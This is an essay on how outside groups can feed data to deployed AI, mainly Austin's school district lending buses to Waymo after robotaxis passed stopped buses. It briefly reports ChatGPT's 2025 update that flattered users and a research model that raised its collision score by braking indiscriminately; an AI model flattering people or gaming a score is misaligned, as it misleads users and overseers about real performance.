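# Can Affected Communities Supply Training Signal to Deployed AI?

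## How outside data can change a deployed AI system

Companies keep changing their AI products after release. They retrain the models, edit the rules and maps used with them, and give new instructions to the staff who supervise them. Most of the data for these changes comes from the companies' own products, but people outside the company sometimes try to supply it. The school district in Austin, Texas, lent its buses to the driverless-taxi company Waymo so that engineers could record them. Users rate chatbot answers, and campaign groups send social media companies examples of posts that the companies' filters got wrong.

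A model is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers determine what it does with an input, such as a camera image or a typed question. Training adjusts those numbers, and a training signal is any information a company uses to adjust them. A deployed system is the whole product in public use, including its models, fixed rules, maps and human helpers. Complaints about "the AI" are usually about the deployed system, and the person complaining often cannot tell which part went wrong.

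An affected community is the people a system affects, whether or not they use it or pay for it. NIST's *Appendix A*, a list of roles around AI systems from the US standards agency, separates end users, who use a system for their own purposes, from affected individuals and communities, who may never interact with it. For example, a robotaxi passenger has an account, a way to rate the trip and some value as a customer, while a child waiting at a bus stop the car passes has none of these. A driving fault that endangers the child might even make the passenger's trip a little quicker. A company can therefore have a lot of user feedback that contains nothing about the people on the pavement.

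### Demonstrations, labels and ratings

A demonstration is an example of a situation, or of correct behaviour in it, that someone stages or records for a system to learn from. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) generated demonstrations by computer. They reconstructed real streets as virtual scenes, added a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, and had a simple rule-following program drive through correctly. For each moment of the drive, they paired the camera view with the path the program took next, and trained driving models to produce that path from that view.

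A label is a judgement attached to an example, such as "hate speech" on a post or "stop arm extended" on a photograph of a bus. Labels teach a model to recognise things but not how to respond to them, so a self-driving car could identify a stop arm and still drive past it. A rating records whether an output was good or bad, or better than another, but doesn't show what a good output would look like.

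Chatbot makers use demonstrations first and then ratings, both after an initial round of training on a large amount of text. That initial round teaches the model only to predict what comes next, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model may then respond to a quiz question with another quiz question. Its makers next train it to imitate good answers. In OpenAI's version of the ratings stage, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses, the company scores them on several measures, and training makes high-scoring kinds of responses more likely.

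Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For most outside groups, it is the realistic way to change a model. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) concede that no community process can overcome the cost and scale of building the underlying large general models. They also cite research that found most participation came after the main design decisions.

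### Four ways to settle a complaint

In a hypothetical case, robotaxis picking up passengers keep blocking the driveway of a kidney clinic whose patients arrive by van. The clinic's manager films the blockage on thirty mornings and sends the recordings to the robotaxi company.

The company could retrain its model by labelling the recordings "driveway in use", adding them to the training set, and training until the cars leave such driveways clear. It could change a fixed rule or map, with an engineer marking that stretch of kerb as no-stopping. It could change what its staff do. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance staff to advise cars that are unsure what to do, and a manager could tell these staff to move on any car that stops there. Or the company could restrict where and when the system operates by drawing a geofence (a digital boundary that vehicles must stay out of) around the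 block during clinic hours.

From the clinic's front window all four look alike. The vans get in, and the company may well thank the clinic for its data. But only retraining used the recordings as training signal. In the other three cases they were evidence that a problem existed, and a phone call might have done as well. The difference would appear at a second clinic across town that nobody has filmed. A retrained model has some chance of leaving that driveway clear too, while a no-stopping mark covers one address. (An engineer could write a broader rule against stopping across any driveway, though it would work only where the map already shows one.)

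Retraining is not necessarily the better remedy. An engineer can edit a map quickly and check the edit by looking at it, whereas a model retrained on thirty clips might learn the wrong lesson, such as avoiding vans. Companies also combine the methods. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes detailed maps as one input to the company's driving system, and a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. If a car starts behaving differently on one street, any of these parts could be the cause.

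In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI reduced the problem by first editing the system prompt, the written instructions that accompany every conversation, and then restoring the previous model. User feedback helped bring about these changes, but neither involved training a model on that feedback.

Some deployed systems contain no trained model, so outside data can't retrain them. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies legal rules that people coded by hand. Outside data could at most get a rule corrected, which might happen if a claimant proves Avola wrong.

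### From report to release

If the company does choose to retrain, the clinic's recordings have to get through its training pipeline, the steps from an incoming report to a changed product. Engineers often call this loop a data flywheel, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists versions at Tesla, Aurora, Momenta and Rivian. Waymo says the inputs to its own flywheel include feedback from "riders and communities" and automated tools that search the driving records for problems.

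The vendor must first receive the report, and this step can fail because there is nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability-reporting policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Such policies are meant for security researchers, so a clinic manager would probably have more trouble reporting a problem. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that even many AI researchers did not know what reporting options they had.

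During triage, someone decides whether the report describes a real fault, how serious it is, and which of the four responses fits. A report can fail at this stage if it lacks detail. According to Longpre and colleagues, a developer needs to know the model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

Reports can also be lost when each is handled on its own. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that one bad experience need not mean a system has a general fault, so they propose collecting reports about a single system until patterns emerge. The Dutch city may have had no such process. Complaints there went to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the city's impact assessment called errors "so marginal that no number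 can be attached to it". de Troya and colleagues used documents, interviews and workshops to work out how this could fail. Staff could settle complaints one at a time without anyone noticing a pattern or filing a change request, and the developer would never correct the tool. They did not observe this happening.

Next, the company has to label what the recordings show. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding an object, but people or trained models must supply the labels when success is harder to judge. A blocked driveway is one of the harder cases. Waymo uses automated labellers, and one with no category for "driveway in use" might label the clips "stationary vehicle, no collision", which would teach the model nothing.

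The company may also prefer its own footage, because a phone at a clinic window does not capture what a car's cameras, radar and laser sensors capture. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the training examples start from the fleet's own driving. An AI model called the Critic flags a poor manoeuvre, and the company generates a better one for the driving model to learn from. In a process like that, engineers would most likely use the clinic's recordings to choose which mornings to pull from the cars' logs, so the clinic would influence the training without its recordings becoming training data.

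Selection determines which labelled examples go into the next round of training, and in what proportion. Luo and colleagues publish their rule. They sort test scenarios into groups by difficulty and measure how often the model fails in each. A group's share of the next batch of data is its failure rate divided by the sum of all the groups' failure rates, with a small minimum for every group. If three groups had failure rates of 60%, 20% and 20%, the first would get 60% of the new data. With this rule, one model reached a collision-free rate of 0.751, compared with about 0.69 when the researchers spread the data evenly or at random. But a situation without a group has no failure rate and gets no new data, so an outsider concerned about clinic driveways would first need someone at the company to make them a category.

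Examples added to the training data may still make little difference. Developers mix new data with old so that the model keeps its earlier skills, and thirty clips might have no noticeable effect among a whole fleet's driving data. One training signal can also weaken another. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal, alongside other changes that each looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

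The company tests the new candidate against the model already in service. The loop in *Physical AI* keeps a candidate only if it outperforms its predecessor, so a model that clears the clinic's driveway but merges badly on motorways would be rejected, along with the clinic's fix. A model can also pass tests when it should have been rejected. Luo and colleagues trained a model called AutoVLA until its collision-free rate rose from 0.261 to 0.579 on a test that asked for a driving plan at fixed moments. In a running simulation, where the model's decisions affected what happened next, its rate of hitting pedestrians had risen from 0.356 to 0.749. Two further rounds of training, this time in the running simulation, cut that rate to 0.123.

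A finished fix must still be approved for release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria and a set of internal boards that safety-relevant software must satisfy, and this review can delay or block a fix. A fix can also be withdrawn after release. Companies often release updates in stages and withdraw them quickly if something goes wrong, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats as a standard precaution because offline tests cannot fully predict behaviour in use. Updates tend to bundle many changes, so a fix can be lost because of a problem elsewhere in the same update. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, it also withdrew work on memory and fresher data.

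Monitoring is the last step, and it can restart the loop. Companies watch for distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which they collected their data and those in which the system now operates, such as when the clinic moves its entrance. But monitoring finds only what somebody measures or enough people complain about. Dai and colleagues observe that ChatGPT's flattery was noticed because it affected users of every kind and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affects only one clinic's patients, and that nobody would post about for entertainment, is easier to miss.

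### What counts as a meaningful contribution

A company could truthfully announce that it had "received community data" even if the recordings never left an inbox. Here, a contribution is meaningful if the data reached training, the system's behaviour changed in the intended way, outsiders could check the change, and the change lasted.

Outsiders will usually struggle to confirm that their data was used in training. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that makers of proprietary models decide what to disclose about their training data and usually keep its detailed composition private. Outsiders can't tell by watching the street either, because a map edit and a retrained model can both result in a clear driveway.

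We specify "in the intended way" because a score can improve for a bad reason. For every scene with a hidden pedestrian, Luo and colleagues built a twin without one. When they left the twins out of training, the collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944. But in the scenes without a pedestrian, the measure of forward progress fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and unnecessary braking rose from 0.003 to 0.050. The model had learned to brake indiscriminately. Similarly, if a clinic counted only blocked mornings, its count could improve because robotaxis had stopped picking up anyone nearby, including the clinic's patients.

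Checking therefore requires cases where the system should act and matching cases where it should not, in addition to a count of complaints. Preferably, the developer has not used these cases to tune the model. Luo and colleagues kept such a set sealed from every training decision. An outside group could assemble a similar set for behaviour visible from the street, but for a social media filter it would need the company's cooperation or a way to submit test posts.

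A fix may not last, because any later update can cause a regression, in which an old fault returns or a new one appears. When Luo and colleagues taught two of their pedestrian-trained models to halt at stop signs, the collision-free rates fell from 0.765 to 0.733 and from 0.579 to 0.569. Those losses are small, but they followed the addition of a single skill, and the researchers were checking for them.

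A complaint can get results without supplying any training signal. If the company geofences the block, the clinic gets what it wanted, possibly sooner and more reliably than through retraining, but its recordings have not changed the model.

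## Austin's school district and Waymo's robotaxis

In early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for four hours so that the company's cars could record the buses' warning lights. Waymo's robotaxis had been driving past stopped school buses in the city since the start of the school year, and they did it again after the session, before Christmas. The case is unusually well documented because the district had cameras on its buses and two federal agencies investigated, but Waymo has never said publicly whether it trained anything on the parking-lot recordings.

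### Violations on the district's own cameras

When a school bus in Texas flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) to load or unload children, other drivers must stop. Austin Independent School District, or Austin ISD, has cameras on its buses to catch drivers who don't. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, explains the process in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A contractor, BusPatrol, uses software to pick out possible offences, and its staff discard the doubtful clips. District police review the rest and mail a $300 citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a robotaxi is Waymo.

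Nobody at the district was looking for robotaxis until a video from Atlanta went viral. The video led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus on 22 September. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

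The Atlanta case prompted Austin ISD to search its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, Pickford says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the cameras had been recording violations since the first week of classes. By October the district had found 12. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the Austin station KXAN reports what its journalists saw in the videos. Some cars never stopped. Some passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second. Others stopped for a few seconds and then drove around the bus. Children were visible in six of the videos.

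On 29 October the district's lawyers asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines for seven citations. The district might have had no case without the enforcement cameras on its buses. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because of these cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone witnessing a violation.

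### The November update

Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. The district replied on 20 November with a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). The count had reached 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, and five of them had happened after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car stopped for a student crossing in front of it, then drove past the bus while the student was still in the road.

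Those five violations don't necessarily show that the update failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo later told NHTSA that it had installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November. All five violations fell within that period, and the last of the 19 took place on 14 November. The district had evidently taken Waymo's letter to mean that the fix was already in place.

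A violation on 1 December is harder to attribute to a missing update, because every affected car had the update by then. In Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, says a bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car drove past it.

### The pause Waymo refused

The district's letter also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee they would obey the law. A pause requires no recordings or diagnosis of the fault, but it would have stopped Waymo's service for just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours.

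Waymo declined the request. Pickford said the company "disagreed with our risk assessment", and Waymo told KXAN that the updates had meaningfully improved performance. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka (2025), asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had paused as requested or planned to, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall. Reuters asked Waymo why it had refused, but the company's statement, in a story carried by Republic World (2025), did not answer the question.

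Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, suggests several measures short of a citywide pause. Waymo could use the bus-tracking app that Austin ISD has had since 2016 to keep its cars away from scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or it could put human safety drivers in the cars. The cars could also treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, regardless of its lights. That rule would cause some needless waiting, but the cars would depend much less on reading the lights correctly.

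In November 2026, Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two traffic incidents prompted California regulators to intervene (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). Those regulators issue the permits that robotaxi companies need to operate in the state, while Austin ISD could mail citations and threaten to sue.

### What the recall covered

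Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December 2025 to conduct a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo and already updated, so it added a completed repair to the federal record without changing the cars. The November update and the December recall refer to the same software, although Koopman and others count them as two failed fixes.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its driving software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. Under the November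 update, staying stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm takes priority over clearing the way.

So this was a regression. The cars probably recognised the bus, since in the cases Waymo describes they had already stopped or were stopping for it. More labelled pictures of buses might therefore not have helped. Waymo does not specify in its description whether its engineers retrained a model, edited a rule or did both.

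The explanation also covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations by 14 November. Koopman objects that the explanation doesn't match the videos, since many of the cars never visibly slowed down, and those that stopped and restarted were generally not moving out of the bus's way. Waymo may have dealt with some of these cases separately. It told NHTSA that the November software contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, but did not describe them.

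### Four hours with seven buses

The recording session took place in early December, after the software fix and around the time of the recall. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, describes it in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and for four hours his staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. Hafezizadeh says he offered to hold the session, but WIRED, which investigated the episode in March 2026, reported that Waymo proposed it. School Transportation News reports that the district has 519 buses, while WIRED reports more than 550.

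According to WIRED, the cars recorded the buses' amber and red lights at varying distances. Amber lights warn that a bus is about to stop, and red lights mean that traffic must stop and wait. A session like this can produce clean labels because the people running it know which lights are on and how far away the bus is, so nobody has to infer this from the footage. It also records the lights through Waymo's own sensors, which the district's cameras could not do.

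But from the available descriptions, the recordings were labelled examples, not demonstrations of driving. They could help a car that missed the lights or mistook red for amber, but not one that drove on because its software prioritised something else. Waymo's interest in the lights might mean it suspected a recognition problem as well as the fault it reported to NHTSA, though it has not said so.

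It is unclear what happened to the recordings afterwards. In January 2026 Waymo described the session to FOX 7 Austin as "a collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was "reviewing these learnings". On 4 February its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, went a little further, telling a Senate committee that the company was collecting data with the district and "incorporating those learnings into our systems" (CBS News, *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*).

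Waymo may have added the recordings to a training set, or its engineers may have used them as a test or watched them and adjusted a setting. Waymo has not said which, and it has not published how well its cars recognised the buses before and after. If a later software release used the recordings, outsiders don't know which one.

On 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo for some of the relevant background in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including how the company's cars detect and classify stopped school buses, how many each car had encountered, and what related design changes the company had made since March 2020. The agency can fine a company that doesn't reply, but a school district that lends its buses can't require the company to share the results unless it negotiates that right.

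Further violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. Hafezizadeh said there were "another two or three violations" after the session. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, gave WIRED two explanations, that the data came from a parking lot and that retraining on it could take weeks or months. If the second is right, the cars that passed buses in December were almost certainly running software finished before Waymo could use the recordings, so those violations don't show whether the data was any good.

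The parking lot is a more lasting problem because it creates a distribution shift. On a real street, a bus may be half hidden by a lorry or seen at an angle from a side road, as in Atlanta, where Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign had not been visible to its car. Children cross, and other drivers ignore the bus. A model could learn to detect the lights reliably in an open lot and still miss them on the street. The session was still a reasonable way to get many views of the lights quickly and safely, but Waymo would also have needed examples from ordinary bus routes to be confident in the result.

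### The morning of 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary account of one violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is the only detailed public reconstruction of what happened inside the system and the source of the facts below.

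At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane beside the Waymo. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

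The car behaved correctly until the human agent replied. It had stopped and sent the agent a question about the exact condition that should have kept it stopped. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. Recordings of amber and red lights could not have prevented that mistake, because they train the car's software, not the agent.

Better training might have made the software certain enough about the lights that the car didn't consult a person, but the NTSB has not said why the car did so. Waymo may have programmed its cars to check with a person at some stopped buses regardless of the software's confidence level. And if a person's answer can override the software's reading of the lights, improving that reading doesn't remove the risk. More promising remedies would be to give agents a clearer view of the scene, require a second opinion before a car passes a school bus, or keep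 the car stopped whenever its own sensors still detect an extended stop arm.

The district could not work this out from its own footage. A stop-arm camera shows a car stopping, waiting and driving past the bus, whether it moved off because an agent said "No" or because its software calculated that it was in the way. Only the record of the exchange with the agent distinguishes the two cases, and Waymo holds that record. Austin ISD and Waymo are now both formal parties to the NTSB investigation, which may be a better way to find the causes than lending buses was.

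The NTSB has published this kind of detail for only one incident, so it would be a guess to say that remote assistance caused the other violations. The NTSB is also examining a violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the March violation happened while children were boarding. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

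Koopman's explanation is that school buses are hard for a system that learns mostly from examples. At a stop sign on a post, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear, but when the same sign is on the side of a bus, the driver must wait until it folds away. A stop sign held up by a crossing guard means something different again. The bus rule also has exceptions, such as in Texas, where drivers on the far side of a divided road don't have to stop. A model trained on vast numbers of ordinary stop signs and relatively few school buses might apply the ordinary stop sign rule to buses, which would fit Hafezizadeh's remark that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign. Koopman suspects that a change in Waymo's use of machine learning made the problem worse, but he presents this as speculation.

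The public evidence points to at least two separate faults: the software that restarted too early and the agent's wrong answer. Koopman's reading of the videos suggests another fault, in cars that barely reacted to the bus. I infer from what the district's session recorded that the session could have helped mainly with those cars.

### Are ticketed humans better learners?

Pickford acknowledged that Waymo's 24 violations were a small share of the more than 7,000 violations the district had cited. He said about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. School Transportation News similarly reports in *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* that 1% of ticketed drivers reoffend. Koopman concludes that human drivers are "more trainable" than a Waymo robotaxi.

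The comparison is unfair because one person encounters only a few stopped buses, while the same software drives Waymo's whole fleet, which encounters many. Suppose a woman has a 1 in 500 chance of illegally passing any stopped bus, and she encounters ten more after getting a ticket. Even if she learned nothing from the ticket, she has about a 98% chance (0.998^10) of avoiding another violation.

Now suppose that 200 robotaxis, about the number Koopman gives for the Austin fleet, also meet ten buses each, with the same 1 in 500 chance of a violation each time. Over those 2,000 encounters, the fleet would commit four more violations on average, and its chance of committing none is under 2%. The woman would seem to have corrected her driving and the fleet would seem unable to, even though they drive equally well around buses.

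These numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour the district. People who get tickets are probably more likely than average to pass a bus illegally. If they had a 1 in 20 chance of doing so at each encounter, about 40% would reoffend within ten encounters unless the ticket changed their behaviour. A reoffending rate of 2% would then be impressive. We can't tell from the district's figure which of these possibilities is true.

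Koopman also compares violations per vehicle. Austin's 200 robotaxis had 24 violations, a rate of 12%, against about 1% for the city's human drivers. This comparison is fairer, but robotaxis spend far more of the day on the road. NHTSA put Waymo's fleet at roughly 2,000 cars driving two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each, which is perhaps four times what a typical American driver covers. If Austin's robotaxis drive similar distances, Koopman's twelvefold gap shrinks to about threefold per mile.

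The best measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Peña told senators that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week, but he gave no figure for Austin. The district also doesn't know how many stopped buses human drivers there encounter.

However, the district has a good point about the shared driver. Waymo can change the behaviour of every car within two weeks, as it did in November. A city has to reach its human drivers one at a time, and new offenders keep appearing however well the tickets work. If a robotaxi fleet keeps committing the same offence after an update meant to stop it, either the update was inadequate or something else is also wrong.

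Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. Peña told the senators that, over more than 100 million miles, its cars were 10 times less likely than human drivers to be in a crash causing serious injury and 12 times less likely to be in one that injured a pedestrian. Waymo also reported no collisions from the school bus fault. The company says it believes the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

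The crash figures do support an argument against the pause. If Waymo had withdrawn its cars for eight hours a day, many of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who injure pedestrians much more often, according to Waymo's figures. The 12 January incident also shows how badly people can behave around a school bus.

But crash totals are a poor measure of how a car handles one uncommon situation. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release that introduced the fault, so most of its safety record comes from earlier software. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in each situation, and should stay out of situations where it isn't. By that standard, a good average safety record wouldn't excuse Waymo's record at school buses.

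### The federal recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a past recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, which is about three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The news site Bot Mutiny (2026) reviewed the agency's filing in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* and reported that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update.

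This is the strongest evidence so far that the update did not solve the whole problem, but NHTSA has not concluded that the update failed. In the query, NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, which could lead to a new or wider recall. Some of those incidents may have had causes the update was not meant to address, such as the agent's answer on 12 January.

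Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, it is a big change, because at the previous autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin's cameras would have caught about 30 in the months of school between March and November. But some violations may not lead to citations, since a citation requires a bus with a camera and a district that issues tickets. Even if the improvement is real, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the bus recordings contributed to it.

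The public counts of violations don't agree with one another:

| Count | Source | As of |
|---|---|---|
| 19 in Austin | Austin ISD | 20 November 2025 |
| 20 in Austin | FOX 7 Austin | December 2025 |
| 24 in Austin | FOX 7 Austin | Mid-January 2026 |
| 23 in Austin, 9 in Atlanta | Education Week | Late January 2026 |
| 25 in Austin | School Transportation News | Undated |
| 19 in Austin, 6 in Atlanta | Reuters | 9 November 2026 |
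| 8 Austin citations | NHTSA, as read by Bot Mutiny | 6 November 2026 |

Most of the Austin figures are consistent when ordered by date. The district had counted 19 violations by mid-November, and one on 1 December made 20. Three more in December and one on 12 January brought the total to 24, one on 14 January made 25, and the one on 25 March would make 26. The figure of 23 in Education Week (2026) was probably slightly out of date when it appeared. A year after the district's letter, Reuters was still reporting the total as 19, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) traces that number to correspondence the district sent to regulators.

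NHTSA's finding is harder to reconcile with this list, because 19 of the 26 Austin violations came before the update was complete and only seven came after. A count of Austin alone would show the opposite of what the agency found. NHTSA must have left out many of the early Austin violations or included many later incidents that are not public. Its filing lists eight citations from Austin, close to the seven known violations after the update, but that may be a coincidence. The agency marked both the number of incidents Waymo reported and the overall total as confidential.

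## Fire, police and city requests to robotaxi companies

Austin's fire department has offered Waymo a more ambitious exercise than the school district's parking-lot session. At a city council committee meeting on 29 April 2026, Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said his firefighters would lay out hose lines, set up intersections and give hand signals so that Waymo could work through situations its cars were handling badly. "They have yet to take us up on that," he says in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*.

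The scenarios matched real incidents. Holmes told the committee that in October 2025 a Waymo car entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck there once the hose filled with pressurised water. According to the Austin Chronicle, Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said officers had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars followed traffic lights more reliably than the hand signals of an officer directing traffic.

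Unlike recordings of bus lights, sessions like these could teach a car how to respond. A human driver could obey each signal while the car recorded the manoeuvre, giving the model a demonstration to imitate. A model trained only on real commands might learn to obey anyone who raises an arm, so the department could also stage confusing cases, such as a firefighter waving to a colleague or a bystander waving the car through.

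Like the parking-lot recordings, these would be tidier than real emergencies, where firefighters may be half turned away, in smoke or darkness, signalling to several drivers at once. Waymo may think it already has enough examples, or may not want to repeat the exercise with every fire department in the cities it serves. Both explanations are guesses, because the company told FOX 7 Austin only that it continually takes in feedback from local partners.

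### Sirens in Arizona

Waymo has accepted this kind of help before. On 28 June 2017, police and firefighters in Chandler, Arizona, drove emergency vehicles around its minivans. Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017) describes police cars, motorcycles, ambulances and fire engines following, passing and leading the minivans while their sensors collected samples at various speeds, distances and angles. The session ran from 5:15 to 9:15 p.m. to cover daylight, dusk and darkness, according to Jalopnik's *Google Didn't Actually Pay City To Use Emergency Vehicles*. It took place on a closed road, with one emergency vehicle at a time and the minivans' self-driving mode off.

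Waymo was much clearer about the purpose of these recordings than it later was about Austin's school buses. It said it was building a library of sights and sounds to help teach its cars to respond to emergency vehicles. It was also training the software to judge where a siren was coming from, since a car may need to pull over for a fire engine behind it but yield to one ahead at a junction.

Sirens suit this method well because there are a limited number of kinds and, as with the bus lights, the labels are certain. But Waymo did not publish a comparison of its cars' performance with and without the Chandler recordings. It reported that the minivans could pick up sound from twice as far away as before, but it credited this improvement to new sensors.

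Waymo did not pay Chandler for the vehicles, and the city had no record of a written agreement that might have entitled it to the results. The city's communications director called the relationship mutually beneficial because Chandler hoped for local jobs and safer roads, and its emergency crews got to see the cars up close.

### Training people and training cars

Waymo's first-responder training teaches people how to deal with its cars. By December 2024, the company had trained more than 15,000 police officers, firefighters and paramedics from over 75 agencies. In December 2025, it launched an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices (GHSA, 2025). The sessions cover tasks such as disconnecting a car's power and freeing a passenger. They may well save time in an emergency, but they don't change how the car drives.

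San Francisco officials asked for more than this in 2023. In their part of *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a set of presentations to the state's utilities regulator, they complained that the companies' courses did not address current problems. They wanted the companies to pay the city's costs and to develop improvements in workshops with emergency crews, who would also evaluate the results. The improvements they listed included obeying human traffic control, responding to lights and sirens, and staying out of areas marked with caution tape. Holmes's offer almost three years later would have addressed some of the same issues.

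Waymo says emergency crews have influenced its technology. It used closed-course tests and research with officials in San Francisco and Phoenix to develop several features, including better siren detection, responses to hand signals and a secure way for an officer to take over the car. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, confirmed in closed-course tests that the cars could recognise officers' instructions. Engineers can learn what to build from research with officials without receiving any recordings from them, so this account does not establish that the officials provided training signal.

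### The shooting on Sixth Street

At 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, Austin's emergency dispatchers received the first call about a shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street, where a gunman killed three people and injured 15. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped across Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route.

A customer leaving a nearby bar had ordered the car. In a statement carried by the Dallas Observer, Waymo said the car met emergency crews near the pickup point and immediately began a U-turn "to clear the way". If so, moving was the correct response, but the U-turn put the car across the ambulance's path. A police officer got into the Waymo car and drove it to a parking garage within two minutes of reaching the scene, according to the Texas Tribune.

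The takeover procedure, one of the features Waymo says it developed with emergency officials, had worked. It depended on an officer with access to the controls, not on anything a model had learned. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transport, told the Tribune that officers had no such way to move a driverless car four years earlier.

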